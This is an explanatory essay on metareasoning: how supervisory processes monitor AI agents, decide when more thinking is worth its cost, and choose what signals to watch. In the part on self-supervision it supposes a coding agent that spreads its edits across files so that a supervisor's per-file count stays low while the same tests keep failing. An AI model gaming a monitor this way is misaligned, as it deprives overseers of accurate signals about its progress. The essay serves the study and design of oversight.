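# Metareasoning over AI agents: monitoring and intervening from a supervisory process

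## The agent, its supervisor and what passes between them

Metareasoning is reasoning about a reasoning process. In artificial intelligence, the word covers arrangements in which one process follows how another is working on a problem and can intervene by giving it more time, pointing out a mistake, redirecting it or stopping it. The idea draws on the work of psychologists in the 1970s, who studied how people judge and steer their own thinking and named this metacognition, and of computer scientists around 1990, who wanted programs that could work out when more computation was worthwhile. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) traces both lines into current work on language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding tools. The subject has become practical because these models now edit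 files, run commands and send email, often for many steps with nobody checking each one.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test suite (the automatic checks that show whether code still works), and after 40 steps it is still editing the same file. It may be one edit away from finishing, or the fault may be in another file and the next 40 steps will look like the last 40. To tell these cases apart, a supervisor, meaning a process that watches the agent and can change what it does, would need to know what the task was, which edits the agent has tried and whether the number of failing tests is going down. It would also help to know how earlier runs like this one ended. The supervisor would also need some power over the agent in order to act on its diagnosis.

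The supervisor would not need to know how to repair the test suite. In the mathematics system of *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), one language model (the Reasoner) does the mathematics, another (the Verifier) checks it, and a third (the Meta-Strategist) supervises both. The Meta-Strategist's instructions compare its role to that of a PhD adviser and include the line "Read the situation, not the math". It is told to look for a Verifier that keeps raising the same concern or a Reasoner that keeps returning to an idea that does not work, and to stop if it starts drafting proofs itself. It keeps one continuous memory for the whole problem, while the sessions of the other two can start afresh.

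### The agent and its trajectory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes an agent as such a model in a loop, together with planning, memory, tools and the control flow that determines which call comes next. In the coding agent's loop, roughly, a program gives the model the task and the text so far. The model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought) and requests an action, such as an edit or a test run. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

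The full record of one run is its trajectory, which Upreti and colleagues write as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k).$$

Each $a_i$ is something the agent does, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and each $o_i$ is what comes back, with $o_0$ as the starting point. A researcher who studies the run a week later has all of $\tau$, but a live supervisor has only the prefix, the part that has happened so far, which for the coding agent means everything up to $o_{40}$. Forty edits to one file look like a dead end if the full record shows that the next hundred achieved nothing, and like sensible persistence if it shows that edit 43 fixed the fault, but the prefix at step 40 could be identical in both cases.

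An intervention is anything the supervisor does other than let the agent continue. The supervisor might warn the agent, offer a hint, undo the last action and let the agent try again (a rollback), pass the task to a stronger model or a person (a handoff), or end the run.

Upreti and colleagues argue that the usual components of an agent don't include a layer that monitors and regulates the whole run. Many agents have loops for reflecting and retrying, but these mostly revise the latest answer. This explains fairly well how the coding agent gets into trouble. Each edit is a reasonable response to the latest error message, but no part of the system checks whether forty such edits add up to progress.

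### Two levels, and then a third

The standard model of the missing layer comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) use the example of a student preparing for an exam, who learns the material and also judges how well the learning is going. Their model has three principles. Thinking divides into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level above it. The meta level contains a changing model of the object level. Information flows up through monitoring, and decisions flow down through control. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

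The rest of the arrangement depends on the supervisor's model of the agent. Nelson and Narens rely on an older result by Conant and Ashby (1970), that a system needs a model of a changing process to steer it from its present state to a goal. For the coding agent, this model could be as simple as an expectation that fewer tests will fail as the agent takes more steps. The supervisor can then learn something even when monitoring shows no change. Nelson and Narens note that the meta level can still record the time, and the progress one should expect depends on how long the process has been running. If the same tests are still failing, a fortieth edit to the same file is stronger evidence that the agent is stuck than a third edit.

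In their account, control can start, continue or end an action. So a supervisor that lets the agent continue at step 40 has also made a decision, and it may be a bad one.

Control returns no information by itself, so monitoring has to be a separate part. Nelson and Narens describe what remains when a piece of this arrangement is missing. Control without feedback would be a program that restarts the coding agent every hour, whatever state it is in. Monitoring without control, which they liken to a time traveller who may not affect history, would be a dashboard that nobody acts on. If influence runs equally both ways, as between two department heads discussing their departments, neither side is the meta level of the other. The same is true of two coding agents that review each other's work.

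Ji and colleagues also count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for evaluation or control. Language models seem to fall short here. Upreti and colleagues interpret the experiments as showing that models' reported confidence correlates with whether they are right, but that the models often fail to use this signal when choosing what to do.

Monitoring can also be wrong even when the loop around it works as designed. In an experiment reported by Nelson and Narens, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall all of it in a coming test. They stopped when they felt ready, then recalled 49%. Nelson and Narens therefore treat people's reports about their own minds as useful but imperfect readings that should be checked against results, and a supervisor's readings should be treated the same way.

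Cox and Raja (2008) keep the two levels and add a third beneath them in *Metareasoning*, a short manifesto for AI researchers. The ground level is the world, where files change and tests run. At the object level, the agent perceives the results and reasons about what to do next. At the meta level, another process monitors and controls that reasoning. Adding the ground level separates faults in the agent's reasoning from faults in its environment, which can look alike from a distance. The coding agent's tests may keep failing because its reasoning has gone wrong or because a database that the tests need is down. A hint about the code would help only if the reasoning is at fault.

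Cox and Raja also warn that meta-level control can interfere with performance at the ground level. If the agent really was one edit from finishing, interrupting it at step 40 makes things worse. They therefore want designers to identify the points where a meta-level decision is needed.

### Three jobs with one name

The classical job of a metareasoner is to decide how long to think. Cox and Raja's example is an anytime planner, a program that always has a best plan so far and can keep improving it. The metareasoner compares the expected benefit of more planning with what is lost by waiting, a calculation that has its own theory, and then either requests another plan or lets the program act on the one it has. In its simplest form, this decision doesn't require observing the world.

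Noticing and repairing faulty reasoning requires much more information. Meta-AQUA, a program that Cox and Raja describe, reads stories, tries to explain the odd events in them, and keeps a trace of its own decisions. When an explanation fails, a learning component uses the trace to explain why the reasoning failed, then sets goals for what the program should learn before the next story. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) places this kind of repair in the same tradition as deciding how hard to think, with the difference that repair begins only after the basic process has proved inadequate.

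Overseeing a separate agent is the job closest to what companies now need. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) presents SupervisorAgent, which watches over a team of language-model agents. Its designers believe a supervisor must understand the state of the system more fully than any single agent does, so they give it the overall task, the individual agent's task, that agent's recent actions and a summary of the interactions. They also give it a record of the whole system for diagnosing complicated cases.

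All three can come up in one run: whether the coding agent should think longer before its next edit, whether it has been reasoning from a false belief about where the fault is, and whether something outside it should stop it. A single supervisor might handle all of this, but it would have to estimate the resources that more thinking would use, diagnose the agent's mistake, and have the authority to stop the run.

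Cox and Raja admit in *Metareasoning*, the book that grew out of the manifesto, that the term "metareasoning" is overloaded and has no agreed definition. *Review of Metareasoning* goes further, using the example of Deep Thought, a chess program that chose certain positions to search more deeply than others. Its moves were the ground level, its evaluation of possible continuations was the object level, and its choice of where to search deeper was the meta level. The program fits the schema exactly, yet hardly anyone describes it as metareasoning. If the schema covers that much ordinary computing, it is unclear what the schema excludes.

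This complaint about the word seems right, but it matters less for the practical subject, where one can ask about each system directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds "metacognition" used just as loosely for language models, and asks of every result what exactly the system monitors, how researchers know, and whether the output of that monitoring then controls anything.

### Scoring a supervisor

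Suppose 100 runs of the coding agent reach step 40. Without intervention, 60 would repair the test suite and 40 would not. The supervisor flags 30 of the runs that would have failed and 12 of those that would have succeeded. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks, is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Its false-negative rate, the share of failing or harmful cases it lets through, is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

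The chance that a particular alarm is right depends on how common failure is as well as on the two error rates. Here that chance is 30 in 42, about 71%. If only 5 runs in 100 were heading for failure, a supervisor with the same error rates would raise about 19 false alarms for every 4 true ones.

Many supervisors first compute a failure score, which estimates the probability that the agent will fail if left alone, and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failing runs but also disturbs more healthy ones. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed failure rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of runs with a score of 0.7 fail. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a random failing run scores higher than a random succeeding one, so 0.5 is no better than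 guessing and 1 is perfect.

A score can be well calibrated without separating the runs that will fail from those that will succeed, and it can separate them without being well calibrated. If all 100 runs get a score of 0.4, calibration is perfect because 40% of them do fail, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help a supervisor choose which runs to stop. If every run that will fail gets 0.02 and every run that will succeed gets 0.01, the AUROC is 1, but a supervisor who read the scores as probabilities of failure would never intervene. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also treats the two properties separately. It reports that language models' confidence is generally weak to moderate at separating right answers from wrong ones, and that calibration varies with the task, though studies often find overconfidence.

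### Supervising oneself, or something else

The simplest way to supervise the coding agent is to have it supervise itself. The program periodically asks the model how the work is going and acts on the reply. The alternative is a separate process, which can be another conversation with the same model, a different model, a few lines of ordinary code, or a person.

The argument for self-supervision is that an agent may have access to information about itself that an outside supervisor lacks. Liu and colleagues define introspection as yielding knowledge that starts from internal states and that outside observers cannot get. If the coding agent's model had some internal sign that its theory of the fault was a guess, a self-check could in principle use that sign, whereas an outsider with only the trajectory would have to infer that the theory was a guess. The evidence that models can introspect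 is thin. They can report or control only a small part of their internal activity, and they detect concepts that experimenters insert into it in some scenarios but not others. The access is also not exclusive to the agent, because whoever runs the model can read its internal signals from outside. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a probe (a small classifier that reads such signals) improved a model's decisions about when to use tools.

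An agent that supervises itself lacks an independent view of its work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) points out that an agent's reasoning about its own progress usually shares the same call, context and growing history as the task work. If a debugging agent has spent forty steps arguing that the fault must be in one file, its self-check at step 40 starts from all of that text.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects judgement. They had models write patches for real software problems and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct, then checked the ratings against the tests. When a model saw the patch in a new conversation, as something a user had supplied, its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in a later turn of the same conversation,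 and 0.89 when it did so in the same response that contained the patch. At 0.89, the chance of ranking a broken patch above a working one is about 11 in 100, compared with about 1 in 100 at 0.99. The models mainly overrated the broken patches. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it.

The 0.99 was measured on single patches, so it doesn't show how well a model would judge a forty-step run. The drop is more informative. The bias mostly shrank or disappeared when the examples were written by other models or by people, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples will tend to overestimate how well it works.

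Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy for this bias. *Thinking Before Thinking* goes further by giving the meta level its own steps and tools, and a short summary of the state of the work instead of the full message history. It uses the same underlying models as the agent it is compared with.

That still leaves the faults that the agent and supervisor share. If the coding agent misreads an error message, another copy of the same model may well misread it too. Using a different model helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more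 capable. Newer models have since replaced those studied in both papers, but if the pattern holds, the strongest available supervisor will be more skilled but also more likely to share the agent's mistakes.

How much a shared blind spot matters depends on what the supervisor has to notice. The supervisor can see that the coding agent has misunderstood the fault only if it understands the fault better than the agent does, so it will miss the error if it has the same blind spot. But noticing that the agent has edited one file forty times while the same tests fail only requires counting, which a dozen lines of ordinary code can do without sharing any of the model's misconceptions.

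Most of the classical work also assumes that the agent does not change its behaviour because something is watching it. Nelson and Narens state explicitly that the object level has no model of the meta level. The assumption is harmless for a student's memory, or for a planner that produces the same plans whether or not anything monitors it. It is also convenient, because error rates measured on recorded runs will then hold for live ones. A language-model agent can read about its supervisor in its instructions or infer one from the interruptions, and an agent that reacted to supervision would break the assumption. For example, a coding agent that was halted after every long series of edits to one file could start spreading its edits over five files, which would keep the supervisor's count for each file low while the same tests still failed.

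## Deciding when further thinking is worth its cost

The coding agent could spend another minute reading the error log before its next edit, or it could apply the edit it has already planned. Choosing between these is the simplest control decision a supervisor makes.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the standard theory of this choice around 1990. In their account a computation changes nothing in the outside world, so it has value only if it leads the agent to a better action. Let $\alpha$ be the action that looks best now, and $\alpha_c$ the action the agent would choose after a computation $c$. The value of computation is

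$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = E[U(\alpha_c)] - E[U(\alpha)] - \mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $U$ is the utility of an action's outcome and $E$ is an average over what the agent does not yet know. If the value is positive, the computation is worth running.

Suppose the coding agent has two candidate edits. Edit A would repair the tests with probability 0.6 and edit B with probability 0.5, so without further thought the agent should apply A. There is a 20% chance that the log points to the code that B changes, in which case B would work with probability 0.9. Otherwise A remains the better choice and would work with probability 0.7. If the agent reads the log before choosing, its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74, which is 0.14 higher than if it applies A immediately. If the minute spent reading is as bad as a 0.05 drop in the chance of success, the value of computation is 0.09 and the agent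 should read the log.

If the log could change the agent's confidence in A but never enough to make B look better, the agent would apply A whatever it read. Reading the log would then gain nothing, so it wouldn't be worth any time or compute. Liu's summary of *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists this as one of two cases where computation is pointless. The other is when the gain is too small to justify the time it takes.

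The cost of further thinking can include changes in the world while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to plan its next move as a sandstorm approaches. Planning drains the battery, and if the rover plans for too long, the storm may damage it. For a coding agent, the cost might be the fee for each model call plus the time of a developer waiting for a repair.

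### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

The calculation is easiest for anytime algorithms, which "return some answer for any allocation of time" (*Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming*). The planner in Cox and Raja's example is one of these. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) applies the idea to robots. Deliberation degrades a robot's performance, so looking for the best action in every situation is undesirable even when it is possible.

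A performance profile describes how good the answer tends to be after each amount of time. In this example, each second costs 0.07:

| Seconds | Solution quality | Cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

The best time to stop is after 3 seconds, because the fourth second adds 0.04 to quality but carries a time penalty of 0.07. A supervisor could find this point by looking one second ahead and stopping as soon as the penalty for the next second exceeds the gain in quality.

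The one-step rule fails when progress is uneven. If quality is 0.60, 0.62 and 0.90 after 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the net values are 0.53, 0.48 and 0.69. The rule stops at 1 second because continuing to 2 would lower the net value, so it misses the 0.16 gain from continuing to 3.

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, report that the one-step rule is optimal when returns diminish and the cost of computing doesn't fall, but that real algorithms rarely improve so smoothly. A motion planner may refine one route for a while and then find a much better one on the other side of an obstacle. In almost all of their experiments, the planner needed more than one time step to produce any plan, so a one-step rule that extrapolated from the latest progress would have stopped before there was a plan.

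Debugging is probably worse, since one edit can make a failing test suite pass after little visible improvement. A one-step rule would stop the coding agent long before step 40, even if edit 43 would have fixed the bug.

### When to stop and how often to look

Real profiles are also uncertain, because the same program does well on one problem and badly on the next. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, therefore replace the single curve with probabilities of moving from one quality to another, and find the best stopping rule by dynamic programming. This method starts from the last moment at which the program could stop and works backwards, so that the value of continuing at each moment already includes good decisions later. In its basic form, the value of having an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$ is

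$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{\,U(q,t),\ \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q, \Delta t)\, V(q', t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the utility of stopping now, with the cost of time already subtracted. The second averages over the qualities $q'$ that the program might reach after another interval $\Delta t$.

In the uneven example, suppose quality jumps to 0.90 at the third second with probability $p$ and otherwise stays at 0.62. At second 2, stopping is worth 0.48 and continuing is worth $0.41 + 0.28p$, so the program should continue if $p$ is above 0.25. At second 1, stopping is worth 0.53, so $p$ must be above about 0.43. The threshold is lower at second 2 because the program has already spent the unproductive second.

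A stopping rule of this kind requires knowing $q$, and finding it out also uses resources. Hansen and Zilberstein account for this by having the supervisor choose how long to let the program run and whether to check the result then or simply stop. Their earlier paper, *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving*, lists factors that affect this choice, including how variable the program's progress is, how well the supervisor can estimate the quality of the current answer, and the resources that checking uses.

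Looking at a run's progress is itself a computation, so it is worthwhile only if it can change the supervisor's decision. With the certain profile in the table, it can't, and the supervisor should set a timer for 3 seconds. But suppose half of all runs reach 0.90 by second 2, while the rest are at 0.62 until second 3, when they also reach 0.90. A 3-second timer is then worth 0.69. A supervisor that looks at second 2 and stops the finished runs gets 0.725 on average, minus the penalty for looking. Looking is therefore worthwhile if that penalty is less than 0.035, which is half the penalty for one second of thinking.

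Hansen (1994) argues in *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution* that a system carrying out a plan rarely does best by observing the world constantly or not at all. The best interval between observations depends on the current state and the cost of sensing, so the system can observe more often when it needs to.

How often a language-model supervisor checks an agent's work greatly affects how much it has to read. If each step of the coding agent's run adds about the same amount of text and the supervisor rereads the whole prefix after every step, it has read 820 steps' worth of text by step 40. If it checks every ten steps, it has read only 100 steps' worth, but it might notice a dead end nine steps late. Whether the reduced reading justifies that delay depends on the consequences of nine wasted steps.

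### Deciding how to decide

Dynamic programming finds the best stopping rule when the probabilities are given. Lin and colleagues ask how hard it is in general to decide whether to keep thinking. They model the task as a Markov decision process, in which each action has a cost and leads to new states with known probabilities. They then build a second Markov decision process on top of it, whose states combine the state of the world with the exact internal state of the planning program. At every step, the agent either follows its current plan or waits and thinks.

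Solving the second problem is at most polynomially harder than running the planner on the first. (Budd and colleagues cite this as proof that exact metareasoning is polynomially harder, but the theorem gives only an upper limit.) Lin and colleagues still conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". Writing down the second problem may require running the planner to the end, which leaves nothing to decide. The construction also assumes that one knows in advance how the planner's internal state will change. In the coding case, running the next 40 steps may be the only exact way to learn whether they are worthwhile.

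Metareasoning also creates a regress if it takes appreciable time. Something then has to divide the time between metareasoning and planning, which is a further reasoning problem that itself takes time, and so on.

One can end the regress by making the top level use so little computation that the amount hardly matters. Lin and colleagues do this with a one-step rule. Their agent estimates the gain from thinking for one more step, using bounds that the planner already keeps and assuming that it will never think again afterwards. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can in fact continue thinking. A fixed limit on steps or time takes even less computation. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) analyses mathematically how much of a limited resource should go to metareasoning and how much to the task.

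Another approach is to do the heavy computation before deployment. Budd (2025), in *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, trains metareasoning agents offline for this reason, and warns that without a low-overhead way to predict what more reasoning will achieve, metareasoning uses more computation than it saves. Training still takes computation, but it happens once and serves every later run. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) also learn a policy for choosing computations. They found it close to optimal on three kinds of problem, including deciding when to stop, and useful in an emergency-management scenario even after counting its overhead.

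In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd and colleagues trained a neural network offline to supervise a planner without seeing how good its current plan was. At each of up to 20 decision points, the network chose whether to carry out the current plan or keep planning. It could also switch the planner to faster, rougher settings. Its inputs were a few features of the planner's internal state and some facts about the problem, including how heavily planning time was penalized. During training, the network received feedback on a plan's quality only after committing to that plan. In effect, it learned a performance profile for each kind of problem.

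They tested it on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated grid worlds, a search for undersea treasure and a car race, using eight networks trained from different random starting points. It had the lowest combined cost of thinking and acting in the treasure world. It significantly outperformed every alternative in both worlds (p = 0.01), except that a version without the planner's internal features did about as well in the car race, where the facts about the problem alone were nearly enough.

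One of the alternatives measured the quality of the current plan accurately at every decision point, which increased the computation needed for thinking by 50% to 100%. In the treasure world, its network learned to stop very early every time, because the better information was not worth the extra computation.

These are small simulated worlds, and each network trained for 300,000 or 600,000 steps on problems from the same source as the test problems. A company whose agents repair thousands of similar test suites might collect records on that scale, but a supervisor facing an unfamiliar task has no such profile.

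### A fast model supervising a slow one

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they respond. They often reach an answer partway through this text and then check it again and again instead of stopping. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supervises them with Jev, a proprietary model that takes a text and a statement about it and returns the probability that the statement is true. Jev writes no explanation, so each look at the reasoning takes one short call.

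The reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Jev then reads the problem and up to 2,048 tokens of text, dropping the earliest reasoning if there is too much. To detect overthinking, Jev judges whether the model has reached a final answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific doubt. SOMA treats this as a sign that the gain from further thinking has fallen to zero, rather than estimating the value of computation directly, because another check without a specific doubt is unlikely to change the answer.

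A controller turns each probability $p$ into log-odds and adds it to a running score that cannot fall below zero:

$$S \leftarrow \max\{0,\ S + \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\}.$$

Probabilities above 0.5 raise the score and those below 0.5 lower it. When the score first becomes positive, the controller inserts a reminder for the reasoning model to consider whether its recent checks are useful, and resets the score to zero. If the score then reaches a threshold $h$, the controller takes over, ending the reasoning and making the model write its answer. If the score falls back to zero first, the model continues reasoning, and the controller inserts another reminder if the score rises again. Jev never sees the reminders. The takeover depends on what the model does after a reminder, regardless of what it writes in reply.

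With a threshold of 1.5, two readings of 0.7 after a reminder are enough for a takeover, because each adds about 0.85 to the score. Adding log-odds treats the readings as separate evidence, but successive readings in a long run cover mostly the same text, so the score overstates the evidence. The threshold therefore has to be set by experiment. Qian and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on practice questions, counted how many correct results each one spoiled, and kept the lowest of those that spoiled the fewest. For one of their two models, the threshold for overthinking was 0.25, so a single reading of about 0.56 after the reminder ends the reasoning.

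On 2,117 mathematics and science questions, SOMA cut the tokens written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 36%, while accuracy went from 91.0% to 91.3%. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another small model, it cut tokens by 16% and accuracy went from 84.4% to 84.8%. These gains amount to six or eight questions, with one attempt at each, so they are best read as no change in accuracy. DEER, a rival method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 54%, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

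The savings count only the tokens that the reasoning model writes. Based on the averages for Qwen3-8B, SOMA saves about 1,500 of these tokens per question, while Jev reads more than 10,000 tokens over roughly ten calls. Reading tokens is usually much cheaper than writing them, so SOMA may well save money overall, but Qian and colleagues measured neither the total price nor the delay.

The same controller handled a second problem with a different statement and different text for the reminder and takeover. Some questions lack information needed to answer them, and reasoning models often detect this but still answer by assuming a value. Here the takeover makes the model decline to answer, so it changes the result as well as the length of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B declined 87.2% of unanswerable questions under SOMA, up from 70.5%. It also declined 8.0% of answerable ones, up from 2.4%, and its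 accuracy on those fell from 88.7% to 84.9%. Half the test questions were unanswerable. If both kinds of error matter equally, SOMA improves results overall only where at least about one question in five is unanswerable.

Qian and colleagues also removed parts of the controller on a subset of the questions. Reminders alone reduced overthinking on Qwen3-8B by 16%, compared with 42% for the full system, and barely changed how often the model declined unanswerable questions. Most of the effect comes from the takeover, which the reasoning model can't undo. SOMA has so far been tested only on single questions with two small models. An equally visible sign of wasted effort would be harder to find in a coding agent's forty edits, because an agent still looking for the fault has no final answer to recheck.

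### The same models and allowance, directed differently

An agent on a long task can stop, start a new attempt, or check or repair an old one. New attempts, checks and repairs all draw on the same budget. *Thinking Before Thinking* tests whether it helps to reason about these choices separately. Its main comparison is between two systems with the same underlying models, workers to carry out the task, and maximum number of model calls. The direct-control system chooses each action in a single call that includes the full history of the run. The other system leaves these choices to a separate meta level, or controller, which works from a short summary and can look up earlier results when the summary is not enough.

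The controller goes through four stages. It first assesses what the latest work has established, then proposes what to do next without being told how much of the budget is left, so that ideas requiring many calls are at least considered. It then weighs the proposals against the remaining budget, and finally writes instructions for the workers, choosing which earlier results each one will see. A language model does the weighing in words, without numerically estimating the value of computation. The controller's own calls also count against the budget, so if a cycle uses $c_t$ calls for control and $w_t$ for work, the budget falls from $b_t$ to $b_t - c_t - w_t$.

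The separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons at the largest budgets, which were 1,200 calls for rebuilding programs and 100 for the other tasks. Each cell gives the score under direct control, then the score with the separate controller, in per cent:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
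| Long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Some of these gains are small, and the proof set has only 30 problems, but their consistency is hard to explain by luck. Comparisons with commercial products are less informative. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the separate controller beat OpenAI's coding agent Codex by 13.5 points, but direct control also beat Codex, by 5.7 points.

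When the call budget is small, the overhead of a separate controller can outweigh its benefit. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, the separate controller scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. The separate controller scored higher only with a larger budget. This is a practical form of the regress, since calls used for deciding are not available for the work, and a short run may end before better decisions make up for the lost calls.

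The two systems also used different shares of the same call limit. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 allowed calls, while the separate controller used nearly all of them. The separate controller scored 7.8 points higher but made at least 850 more calls. A user who pays for every call might reasonably prefer the agent that stopped early.

Part of the advantage, then, may come from not stopping too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as the budget grew from 400 to 1,200 but gained only 2.6 points. The experiment changed the stages, the summary and the access to memory at once, so its results don't show which of them matters.

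Unlike an anytime planner, a language-model agent also has to recognise its best answer in order to keep it. *Thinking Before Thinking* therefore treats the chance of success as the product of two probabilities, the probability that a run contains a correct answer and the probability that the agent submits a correct answer if it has one. The separate controller increased the first probability in most settings, and by 20 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs. It had mixed results in picking the right answer from the final candidates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, though, the controller's verdicts separated correct from incorrect answers much better (AUROC 0.88) than the workers' confidence in their own answers did (0.55, close to guessing).

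In the classical theory, if computation took no time or resources, more of it couldn't make an ideal reasoner worse off on average, because the reasoner could ignore whatever it didn't need. Language models don't always ignore what they don't need, so further thinking can make their answers worse. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the separate controller did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggests that further checking led it to abandon correct answers.

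## Choosing what the supervisor watches

A supervisor can base its judgement on a single fact, such as whether fewer tests fail after the latest edit, or on everything the agent has read and written. A narrow signal is usually quick to compute and easy to test, but most faults don't affect it. A broad signal can reveal more, though each look takes more computation and the verdicts are harder to check. For the coding agent, the main options compare roughly like this:

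| Signal | What could raise an alarm | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation for each action | A test run that never finishes | An edit that goes as planned but fixes nothing | Writing the expectations |
| Progress rule | Too many edits in a row | A wrong repair made in good order | Almost none |
| Distance from the task | Work on an unrelated feature | A wrong repair to the right code | A similarity score per step and some model calls |
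| Contract over tool calls | Submitting without running the tests | A bad edit that no rule forbids | Writing the rules |
| Learned critic | A run that resembles past failures | A new kind of failure | Collecting past runs and training |
| Language-model reviewer | Any fault visible in the text | Faults that the reviewer also fails to see | A model call per look |

### Expectations

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, gave the name "metacognitive loop" to a routine that notices an anomaly, assesses it and guides a solution into place. An anomaly is any departure from what the system expected. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, want a system to attach expectations to every action and to have more general ones about how it should perform. One of their examples is a robot vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless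 vehicles. It ran into a fence it couldn't see and kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down to save its motors. An expectation of forward progress would have exposed the problem even though the vehicle couldn't see the fence.

*Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes the loop as a module that designers attach to a host system. The host supplies its sensor readings and the expected result of each action. For a robot told to go to location X, the expected result might be arrival within ten seconds. If the robot is late, the module notes an anomaly and uses a network of probabilities, developed by Schmill and colleagues, to infer which general kinds of failure could be responsible. It then picks the response with the highest expected utility, such as trying again, recalibrating a sensor or asking for help. Designers don't have to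 foresee every fault, because a slipping wheel and a locked door would both make the robot late.

Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring the system's own performance is more practical than watching the world for trouble. The world is too large to model, and nobody knows in advance which parts will matter, whereas the system is small and its performance is measurable. But this approach misses changes that don't affect performance. If a colleague publishes a ready-made fix while the coding agent is working, every edit may still go as expected, and nothing will prompt the agent to look for the fix.

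Anderson and colleagues also weigh the harm from false alarms against the gain from true ones. They conclude that the loop improves performance when

$$D \cdot V > F \cdot I,$$

where $D$ is the number of true detections, $V$ the average gain from each, $F$ the number of false alarms and $I$ the average loss from each. In the earlier example of a supervisor that flagged 30 runs heading for failure and 12 heading for success, the average gain from a true alarm would have to be more than 0.4 times the average loss from a false one. The resources that monitoring uses come on top of this. In their experiments with learning agents, the loop helped most after large changes in the environment, and drastic responses to small changes could make performance worse.

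Expectations can also cover the reasoning itself. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) represents such an expectation as a mental state, a mental process and the state that should follow. For example, there should be a goal before planning and a plan afterwards. In the paper's example, a gardening agent has to protect native plants and remove invasive ones. It sprays herbicide on an invasive plant, and a native plant next to it dies. The agent notices the death but can't explain it, because it doesn't know that the spray also kills neighbouring plants. The missing explanation is a failure of reasoning, so the meta level looks for the cause and sets a goal to learn what the agent doesn't know.

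If the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it could have explained the death, and no meta-level alarm would have followed. That is sensible if the other gardener was responsible, but the expectation requires only that an explanation exist, so a false one would also satisfy it. The coding agent probably has this problem at step 40. It has a theory of the fault and a plan based on it, and both could be wrong.

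If the supervisor expected every edit to make another test pass, it would detect the lack of progress, but it would also raise an alarm at nearly every step of a difficult repair. It therefore has to allow for some unproductive steps.

### Progress rules

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) presents LivePlan, which supervises coding agents with fixed rules. LivePlan updates two records each time the agent proposes an action, before the action runs. The first is a graph of the agent's thoughts and actions, in which repetition appears as a loop. The second reduces the run to a sequence of phases: navigating the code, reproducing the bug, patching it and validating the patch.

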